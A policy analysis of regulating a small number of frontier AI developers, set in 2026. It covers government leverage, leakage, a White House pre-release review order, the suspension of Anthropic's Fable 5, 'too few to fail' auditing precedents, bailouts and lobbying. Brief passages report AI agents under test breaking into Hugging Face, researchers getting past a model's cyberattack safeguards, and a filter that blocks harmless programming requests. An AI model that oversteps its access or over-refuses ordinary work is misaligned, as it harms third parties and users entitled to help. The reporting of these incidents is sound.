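The US federal government has the widest reach. The five leading American developers have their management, most of their staff and much of their computing in the United States. The government controls exports of models and chips, can prosecute companies, and is an important customer. Belfield would add to these powers by allowing only developers that accept oversight to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run.

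California's attorney general can sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in the state. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over a July attack in which AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can make a company hand over documents and change its practices, which a $1 million fine would not do. But such cases often take years, so the threat of a judgment may influence OpenAI's next few models more than the judgment itself.

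The EU has no leading frontier developer, except Mistral under a broad definition. Its leverage comes from controlling access to a market of about 450 million people. The Commission can demand information, fine a developer based on its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. It can't stop the developer from training or selling the model outside the EU.

The Chinese government can regulate Chinese developers much as the US government can regulate American ones. Since 2023, companies in China have had to register many public chatbots with the authorities and assess their security before launch. People disagree about how strictly this limits frontier work. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes AI safety writer Daniel Eth's remark that the United States now restricts its frontier AI more than China does, and replies that China still imposes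 restrictions of its own.

The third premise therefore holds mainly for a developer's home government. Having few developers helps other governments identify which companies to contact, but gives them little leverage over those companies.

### When others do it instead

Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves to developers or places that the rule does not cover. The leakage rate is the increase in the activity outside the rule's coverage divided by the decrease inside it. If a rule stops criminals from using American models for 100 cyberattacks, and they carry out 40 of those attacks with a Chinese open-weight model instead, the leakage rate is 40 percent and the rule has prevented 60 attacks.

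Rules that send customers to foreign developers may not spread dangerous abilities at the same rate. Suppose the US government holds back a new American model, and a company in Jakarta buys a weaker Chinese one instead. The American developer has lost the sale, but the most dangerous abilities have not spread. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing ones. The extra revenue could pay for better Chinese models, so even if few dangerous abilities spread in the rule's first year, many more might by its third.

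Having few developers reduces leakage only if the rule covers most of those near the frontier. American rules don't, because they hardly apply to the Chinese developers. Open-weight models are a greater difficulty, because no government can recall the copies. Barry estimates that they trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which suggests that restricting the closed models would only delay attackers by about half a year. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws in software.

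A restriction achieves nothing if the ability it targets is already available. Bailey notes that the weakness reportedly behind the June action against Anthropic also existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. If that is right, anyone who wanted to exploit it could have used one of those models instead, and leakage could have been close to 100 percent. The fourth premise looks like the weakest. It is most convincing when a rule briefly delays a model that is clearly ahead of every model the rule doesn't cover.

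### The June 2026 order and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the US government tried to influence model releases by working directly with a few companies. According to the James Madison Institute, CAISI had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, and other leading developers had recently agreed to similar tests. In May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign an order that would formalise such cooperation. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the president to object.

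On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

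The 30 days come before a model's release to partners, not its public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order does not limit how long a model may stay with the partners. The choice of the NSA is also unusual. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that it gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified test with the EU's published criteria.

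GPT-5.6 was the first release to test the new approach, and it came before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release on 9 July, 13 days later.

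Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it gave officials a list. But Quartz (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government had approved the partners, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

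The government changed OpenAI's behaviour, since Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch for that day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic only two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this action implicitly threatened every other developer. In the earlier calculation, it raised q, the chance that a refusal would lead to a ban.

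Having few developers made the request practical. Officials in two offices could study one model and discuss about 20 customers, but they could hardly have done so for 200 developers. The request was also a fairly easy test of Washington's influence. If a model earns its highest prices for about six months, a 13-day delay takes up 7 percent of that time, and few customers would rebuild a product around a Chinese model to avoid so short a wait. The episode is good evidence that Washington can delay a release but little evidence of whether it could make a developer give up a profitable product for a year.

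### What informal influence gains and loses

Informal influence is much faster than legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but didn't gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. GPT-5.6 went from early White House briefings to a restricted launch within weeks, and the White House could lift the limits just as quickly. Officials can also discuss a security flaw privately, without revealing it to attackers.

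When a government regulates by request, the result is hard to challenge legally. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the June order rests on no specific statute, and says courts would probably have stopped a compulsory licence without one. A request avoids that review. OpenAI had little reason to sue over a delay it had accepted, and a business waiting for GPT-5.6 had no formal decision to appeal.

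Dealing with firms one by one also makes equal treatment hard to guarantee. The 20 partners had a strong new model for nearly two weeks before their competitors did. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order but acknowledged that choosing partners lets officials favor some companies over others. Developers can also be treated unequally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no public explanation of why the government had singled out Anthropic when, by the company's account, other models had similar weaknesses. Smaller developers have less access to officials. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed the finished framework to selected companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers.

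Public scrutiny suffered most. The administration completed the framework on 1 August. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask the administration to publish it, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In June, before the framework existed, Ball complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to win approval.

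Keeping the test itself secret is defensible, because a developer could otherwise tune a model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long they may take, how they choose partners or where a developer can appeal. Bailey suggests rating each risk by its severity and fixing in advance what the government will do at each level. The Center for American Progress would have Congress give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Both proposals would keep much of the speed.

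A third possibility is a self-regulatory organisation, a body run by the industry under a government supervisor, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. An article in Lawfare, a journal on law and national security, proposes one whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to the supervising agency and then to federal court. The organisation could draw on the companies' experts, though critics fear that the companies would write rules to suit themselves.

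### Would one project be easier still?

If five developers are easier to regulate than 200, one might be easier still. Belfield proposes moving frontier training into a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. The partnership would start as a pilot, grow if the results were good, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Training would take place at a few sites with strict security. Belfield argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to large technology companies or a single country.

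Supervision would be simpler because inspectors would have only one organisation to learn about and no competitor would be rushing to release a model first. Leakage among the participants would end, though developers in China and any others outside the partnership would remain.

But the regulator could no longer compare developers. If a developer insists that it can't block a certain kind of misuse without ruining its model, but two rivals already block it, officials know that the claim is wrong and can ask the rivals how they did it. Economists call it yardstick competition when a regulator judges one firm's costs and performance by those of similar firms. With a single project, officials would have to trust the engineers or build enough expertise to check their claims. Comparison has limits even now, because the strongest models tend to make the same mistakes, so a flaw that all five share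 may look unavoidable.

The government would also be judging a project it had helped pay for. The US Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position, both promoting and regulating nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because of doubts that one agency could do both jobs. Belfield's plan includes an international agency that could act as an outside check, but that agency would also have no second developer to use for comparison.

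The US government opened a second nuclear weapons design laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and scientists at each still review the other's work. A public AI project could likewise maintain two teams with separate staff and models. That would cost more than one team and make secrets harder to keep, but inspectors could compare each team with the other.

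## How few developers can gain power over the regulator

A threatened ban influences a developer only if the developer believes the government would carry it out. A ban also hurts the developer's customers, and when there are fewer developers, each one has more customers and those customers have fewer alternatives. So although a regulator can afford to supervise a small number of developers closely, those developers may doubt that the government would impose a ban, its most severe punishment.

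### When a threat is credible

Let H be the harm that a sanction would prevent and D the damage to the public from losing the developer's services. A government that weighs only these two carries out the sanction if

H > D

D depends mainly on what customers can use instead. Suppose AI models are worth $60 billion a year to a country's customers, and all suppliers are equally large and good. Each has enough spare computing power to take on a quarter more work. Customers who change supplier lose 10 percent of a year's value to retesting and disruption, and those who can't find another supplier with spare capacity lose all of it. The government then removes one supplier for a year.

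| Suppliers before the ban | Work displaced | Work the others can absorb | Damage (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | $12 billion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Two | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | $23.25 billion |
| One | $60 billion | None | $60 billion |

If a ban would prevent $5 billion of harm, the threat of one is credible only with five suppliers, but if it would prevent $30 billion, the threat is also credible with two. The banned firm's share is only two and a half times as large with two suppliers as with five, but the ban does 19 times as much damage because the one remaining supplier runs out of computing power.

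A developer with a clear lead can also be hard to punish, even in a market with many firms, because a ban forces its customers onto worse models. If there are five suppliers but the displaced customers value the other four's models a third less, the damage rises from $1.2 billion to $5.2 billion, and a ban that prevents $5 billion of harm is no longer worth it.

The developer can make the same calculation. If it concludes that D is larger than H, it will put the chance of a ban near zero and ignore the threat, even though a ban would ruin it.

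This weakens only the threat of removal. A fine leaves the service running, so D is close to zero however few firms there are. A government can also restrict only part of what a firm sells, as in the June 2026 order, which did not cover Anthropic's older models. And it may accept a loss once so that other developers believe the next threat.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

A firm is "too few to fail" when a regulator will not remove it because too few others would remain. The usual example is auditing. American law requires listed companies to have an independent firm check their accounts, and by 2002 only five firms were large enough to audit most of the biggest companies.

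That year prosecutors indicted one of them, Arthur Andersen, for destroying documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), a study by the US Congress's audit office, explains that the charge was so destructive because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, suspends convicted felons from practising before it. A convicted firm therefore can't audit listed companies, and many clients left before the verdict. The SEC extended their filing deadlines and set up telephone lines for their questions. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

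The four remaining firms audited companies responsible for 99 percent of all sales by American public companies, according to a 2003 GAO report. The GAO was already warning about firms "believing they are 'too few to fail'" (quoted in Accounting Today's *An Uncertain, and Scary Future*) and about the moral hazard this creates, meaning that a firm takes more risks when it expects others to bear the consequences.

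In 2005, KPMG, another of the four, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that had produced more than $11 billion in false tax losses and earned the firm at least $115 million in fees. Prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to defer the case if it met their conditions. KPMG accepted an outside monitor. It also agreed to pay $456 million, and prosecutors charged nine individuals, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reports that a judge dismissed the charge after the firm had kept to the agreement.

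Prosecutors may have spared KPMG because only three large audit firms would have remained, though the attorney general did not mention the number of firms. Gonzales (2005), in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales*, said that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and affect the national economy. Rediff's *Tax fraud* (2005) likewise reported that government lawyers wanted to avoid job losses like those at Andersen. But Compliance Week found that companies and regulators had feared an indictment would leave even less choice of auditor, and prosecutors almost certainly knew this.

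Prosecutors were also making such deals in other industries. *Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, by the American law firm Caplin & Drysdale, counts 23 with major companies from 2002 to 2005, about twice as many as in the ten years before. KPMG might well have received the same offer even in an industry with fifty large firms. The official record doesn't establish ProMarket's argument that the largest auditors now have a "too few to fail" pass. It fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that prosecutors became reluctant to destroy any large employer after Andersen.

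KPMG was also punished, paying about four times the fees that prosecutors had identified. The market coped with losing Andersen. In 2008 GAO found no significant effect of concentration on audit fees, although 82 percent of large companies said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from. GAO was more worried about losing another firm. In its simulation, the exit of the smallest of the four remaining firms raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration from 2,300 to roughly 3,000.

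The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. A listed company can't go without an audit, but most businesses could use an older model for a while or do the work by hand. A felony conviction automatically ended an auditor's main business, whereas a court can convict or fine an AI developer without switching off its models. New competitors are also more likely in AI. In GAO's survey, 74 percent of midsize and smaller audit firms had no interest in taking on more large public companies as clients, while AI newcomers spend billions trying to win such customers.

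All of this makes an AI developer easier to punish than an auditor. But a banned developer's customers would still need chips, and its computing contracts might take months to reassign, whereas the staff Andersen's clients needed could follow them to other firms. Governments also see AI as a source of military strength and a contest with China, so they would expect to lose more by closing a leading laboratory.

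### Debt and the idea of a backstop

A firm is too big to fail if its collapse would badly damage lenders, suppliers and the wider economy. AI developers and their partners have spent and borrowed so much that governments might protect them from failure even in a market with many competitors.

The debate began in earnest in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government guarantee could lower the cost of borrowing for chips and data centres. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported that Friar replied "Exactly" when asked whether this meant a federal backstop, but soon withdrew the remark. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported that Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want guarantees for its data centres. But Gizmodo noted that Altman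 had predicted, in a podcast released the same day as Friar's remarks, that the government would become AI's "insurer of last resort".

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, rejected a bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* also cites the journalist Shakeel Hashim's argument that if beating China is a matter of survival, public money is the natural conclusion. Sherer points out in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that Sacks said weeks later that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession.

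Sacks's two statements are compatible. With five similar companies, each may be replaceable while their combined investment is too important to lose. A government could then let OpenAI fail but would hesitate to impose a rule that stopped all five from building data centres, because it would be protecting the industry's spending more than any particular developer.

A company's models can also keep running without a rescue, because in a bankruptcy the service can continue under the creditors or a buyer even if the owners lose everything. Debt protects a developer better when its suppliers depend on being paid, as Anthropic's suppliers Google and Amazon do.

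Opposition to a bailout has grown on the left and the right. On 29 October 2026, 13 House Democrats introduced a resolution against emergency lending or new capital for insolvent AI companies, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). The resolution (Casar, 2026) also rejects "exceptional regulatory support", which matters here because relaxing a safety rule to keep a struggling developer in business would be a bailout that costs the Treasury nothing. Democrats won the House days later (Manríquez, *‘Let Them Fail’*, 2026). On the right, *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (Horowitz, 2026) compares the drift towards supporting AI companies with the bank rescues of 2008.

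These declarations make a rescue less likely, but such a resolution is not binding, and politicians facing a crash may change their minds. Help can also come in less obvious forms. In November 2025 a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee criticised OpenAI for seeking wider tax credits, and *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) attacked a construction bill for its favours to the industry. Such measures are subsidies that lower costs for solvent companies, and they don't show that the government would save a failing developer.

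A government that owned shares in a developer would have a more direct conflict of interest. In June 2026 President Trump spoke favourably of a public "partnership" in the leading developers, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50 percent public ownership. Sacks, by then out of office, opposed this (Ma, 2026, in Fortune). If the government held 10 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, an order that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost taxpayers $20 billion, which the regulator would have to add to D.

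### Threats to leave

A developer can also threaten to withdraw from a country before its government has imposed any penalty. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. European politicians objected, and two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Time magazine then reported that OpenAI had privately asked EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. According to Time, the later draft did not treat them that way, so the request may have achieved more than Altman's threat.

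A developer's threat to withdraw fully from a market is rarely believable, because it would lose the whole market to escape one rule. Suppose a developer sells $8 billion a year in the EU and keeps half of that after running costs. Leaving to avoid a $300 million compliance bill would cost it $4 billion a year. If it has competitors, its customers would also move to those that stayed, and might not come back. So a regulator can resist such a threat more easily in a market with a few close competitors than in a monopoly, unless all the developers leave together.

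Developers more often hold back a single product than leave a market, and doing so costs them less. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new image-capable Llama models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The 2025 licence for Llama 4 also excluded companies based there. Meta was giving these models away, so it lost few direct sales. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but it stayed in the EU market, where the AI Act still applied to it.

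It is hard to tell how much such moves influence legislation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. But dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a pause four months earlier, and politicians were probably at least as worried about companies that could not easily leave as about those that could.

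American states face a similar threat because a company can move its headquarters and still sell to the state's residents. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and Altman later said the company had told the attorney general it would not threaten to leave over a lawsuit. The possibility of a move did not stop California from imposing conditions when it approved the restructuring, or from suing OpenAI over a different matter a year later.

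### Lobbying by a small group

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often organise better than large ones. Suppose weakening a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry and the campaign costs $50 million. With five equal firms, each gains $200 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. With 200 equal firms, each gains only $5 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone and each would prefer the others to pay. If the weaker rule costs 100 million households $10 each, the public loses as much as the industry gains, but no household has a reason to hire a lobbyist.

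George Stigler took the argument further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often seek regulation because the state can give them things they can't get in the market, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors. The result, which economists call regulatory capture, is that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (von Thun, 2023) applies this to AI, arguing that the largest companies can use their economic weight and reputation for expertise to get weaker rules. It is an opinion piece by a campaigner against monopolies, and it focuses more on how this could happen than on evidence of particular decisions.

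The companies spend little on lobbying relative to their revenue. In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that total also covered other issues, such as privacy and child safety. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

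Olson's example assumes that all the firms want the same thing, but the AI developers often don't. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 while other companies lobbied against the bill. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A firm may back a rule because it believes the rule is right or because it already complies and its rivals don't. In either case, legislators hear from informed companies on both sides. Capture is most likely on questions where the developers agree, such as cheaper electricity or protection from lawsuits. They have also jointly shown interest in an antitrust waiver for safety talks.

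The auditing industry gives some further reason for caution about the strong version of the theory. GAO asked people in the industry whether the largest firms used their seats on advisory panels to shape standards in their own favour. Some thought so, but most did not raise the concern.

### Information and staff

Regulators need to know how a model was trained, what it can do and how people use it, much of which only its developer knows. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of public disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models.

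The drop exaggerates the change somewhat, because the researchers revised the questions and added companies. But Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and some companies had stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. The lack of information about training compute is a particular problem, since the legal thresholds depend on it.

Regulators can see more than the public does. But where their access is voluntary, as it is for pre-release testing in the United States, a developer can give less access to an agency that causes it problems. With only five developers, the agency can't easily get the lost information from another. A legal duty to provide information removes much of this bargaining power, though officials still have to understand what they receive.

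The same few companies are also the main employers of people with that understanding. An official who wants to work on frontier models later may have only five likely employers, all of them companies that the official now regulates. This can make the official cautious even if nobody offers a bribe. Outside watchdogs recruit from the same pool. For example, Kevin Klyman, one of the transparency index's lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and had no further part in the project. Banning officials from joining a regulated company for two years after leaving government would reduce the conflict, but it would also discourage experts from working for the government. Higher public salaries would help with both problems.

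### Do rules entrench the leaders?

Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over more sales, so a rule may hurt smaller competitors more. The best-known evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studies the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, while appearing to browse from France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

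One week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 percent, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17 percent. Websites had mostly dropped the smaller suppliers and kept the big ones, especially those belonging to Google and Facebook. The increase in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked users for consent, so it apparently came from the websites' choices and not their visitors'. A website may prefer a large supplier because its product is better or because it seems legally safer.

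By the end of the year, both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most, concentration rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of 2018, according to the fuller working paper by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022). The overall recovery may mean that the effect wears off, or that websites relaxed when they saw no enforcement. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The lasting change in advertising favours the second explanation, but the long-run figures are uncertain because the researchers had no clean comparison group and the use of suppliers was already growing.

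Other research is mixed. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) found that small websites were more vulnerable to losing visitors. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found hardly any change in the concentration of tracking companies in mobile apps between 2017 and 2020, and a slight fall when apps were weighted by installations. That comparison could have missed a brief rise in 2018, but it is evidence against a large and lasting one.

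Compliance costs alone are unlikely to keep competitors out of frontier AI. In the earlier entry model, adding $50 million a year to each firm's $4 billion of fixed costs reduces the number of developers from 5 to 4.97. The same cost could ruin a start-up with $60 million in revenue, which is the reason for exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California and New York do.

An exemption doesn't change how customers choose. If a bank's lawyers prefer a developer with a published safety framework and a record of dealing with regulators, a start-up with neither will lose the contract, even though no law required either. A simplified framework that small developers could adopt voluntarily, or a modestly priced independent certificate, would address this better than an exemption.

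Leaving the market alone can also favour the leading developers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, argues that waiting to regulate gives AI companies time to entrench their economic and political power. It recommends rules that make entry easier, such as requirements to treat customers equally and to let competing products work together.

Licensing is the kind of rule most likely to protect incumbents, because it can delay a competitor's entry. A newcomer with fixed costs of $4 billion a year would spend $2 billion during a six-month review before it could sell anything, while established developers kept earning money from models already approved.

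## How well the market absorbs the loss of a model or a developer

A threat to ban a developer is credible only if its customers could manage without its models. The market's resilience, meaning its ability to keep customers supplied, depends on how much of the supply disappears, how good the next best model is, how much spare capacity the remaining suppliers have, and how long customers need to switch.

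### Putting the four quantities together

Suppose a supplier with a share s of the market disappears for T days. Its customers need t days to switch and get nothing in the meantime. After that, the other suppliers have room for a fraction a of the displaced work, on models that are worth a fraction d less to those customers. The total loss, in days of the whole market's normal supply, is

L = s × [t + (T − t) × (1 − a + a × d)]

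If a supplier with a quarter of the market disappears for 30 days, the market loses about 2.9 days of its total supply, assuming that customers switch in three days, the other suppliers can take three-quarters of the work, and the replacement models are worth 10 percent less. The loss rises to 4.8 days if switching takes two weeks, and falls to 1.4 days if switching takes three days but the other suppliers can take all of the work. The calculation assumes that the outage lasts longer than the switch. A customer that needs 40 days to change models has little reason to start if it expects the old one back in 20.

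Spare capacity matters more as the lost supplier gets bigger. The remaining suppliers were serving 1 − s of the market and now have to serve all of it, so they must grow by

s/(1 − s)

If the market loses a model or developer that supplied a share s of all work, and the remaining suppliers have spare capacity equal to a fraction k of what they already supply, they can absorb a fraction k(1 − s)/s of the displaced work, up to all of it.

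| Share of the lost supplier | Growth needed from the others | Displaced work they absorb with 25 percent spare |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 75% |
| 40% | 67% | 38% |
| 61% | 156% | 16% |

If the other suppliers can increase their output by 25 percent, they can fully replace a supplier only if its share is 20 percent or less. The last row uses Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway in June 2026, which probably overstates the problem, because the others would have to replace Anthropic's computing work, not its revenue. Anthropic's share of tokens was 32 percent, and replacing that would require the others to grow by 47 percent. Its tokens probably take more computing than DeepSeek's, so the right figure for that gateway may lie between the one based on spending and the one based on tokens.

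The Herfindahl-Hirschman index doesn't measure how well a market can absorb the loss of a developer. A market with one firm at 50 percent and five at 10 percent scores 3,000, while a market with three equal firms scores 3,333 and so counts as more concentrated. But if the largest firm in the first market disappears, the survivors have to double their output to replace it. If one of the three equal firms disappears, the other two have to raise their output by only half.

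The index also does not measure spare capacity. Two equal firms that each use half their chips score 5,000, and either could take over all the other's work. Five equal firms running at full capacity score 2,000, and the loss of any one removes a fifth of supply until someone installs more chips.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, and a small group of partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work.

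At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that its other models would keep working.

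The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and resells its models, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several less capable ones could produce the same results without a workaround.

Customers could hardly have prepared for the order, because in May even a careful lawyer might not have foreseen that a chatbot could become unavailable overnight. The Commerce Department fairly often sends private letters requiring a licence for dealings with particular foreign buyers, but Just Security called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The department had also advised in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that customers' remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department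 control such access.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's own foreign staff and certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, but it did not cover Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after an absence of about 18 days. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

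The restored model was also slightly less useful, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

### Spending and revenue around the suspension

Two days after the order, SiliconANGLE (2026) predicted that Anthropic would lose substantial revenue from large companies. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central forecast of a stock market listing late in the year at about $1.1 trillion, but gave more weight to bad outcomes. The spending data fit FutureSearch's forecast better.

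| Measure | Developer | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on Vercel | Anthropic | 65% | 61% | 65.1% |
| Spending on Vercel | OpenAI | 13.3% | 16.1% | – |
| Ramp businesses paying | Anthropic | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| Ramp businesses paying | OpenAI | 39.6% | 39.5% | 39.7% |
| Card spending on Slash | Anthropic | – | 47.6% | 67.9% |
| Card spending on Slash | OpenAI | – | 49.9% | 30.0% |

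Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell by four percentage points in June, but total spending rose by 27 percent, according to Vercel, so spending on Anthropic's models grew by about 19 percent. Spending on OpenAI's models grew by about 54 percent even though its share of tokens fell, so customers were sending OpenAI more expensive work. Some of that work may have come from customers who had lost Fable 5. But Anthropic's share in June was about the same as in April, so the unusual month may have been May.

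Customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers. The share of American businesses paying the company rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), while OpenAI's was nearly flat. But some customers may have stayed and spent less.

Data from Slash, a smaller provider of business cards, show a much larger swing, to OpenAI and back, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to the suspension. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI's share of AI spending in the 30 days to 24 June was about 31 percentage points above its level over the previous three months. However, more than half of those 30 days came before the order. The sample is also very unstable. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) reports that total AI spending fell by 39 percent in June and more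 than doubled in July, partly because of occasional large bills.

Anthropic's total revenue kept growing, from an annual rate of $47 billion to $65 billion, according to Morningstar. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* correctly objects that two readings about ten weeks apart can't isolate the effect of a suspension that lasted less than three weeks. However, Fable 5's later sales give a rough upper limit on the revenue lost while the model was off.

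In the month after its return, Fable 5 made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on its models, according to Ramp Economics Lab. Assuming it would have had the same share of spending in June, switching it off for 18 days cost Anthropic at most about two days' revenue. On Vercel's gateway, the model took about a fifth of spending on Anthropic in July, which would raise that limit to 3.7 days. The actual loss was probably smaller, because many customers must have used an older Claude model instead.

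A loss of that size would be hard to detect in Anthropic's accounts. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent on the second. Mowshowitz considers this growth slow by the company's standards. He attributes it to disappointing models, Fable 5's rules on keeping customer data, and OpenAI's strong GPT-6 Astra, and does not list the suspension itself as a cause.

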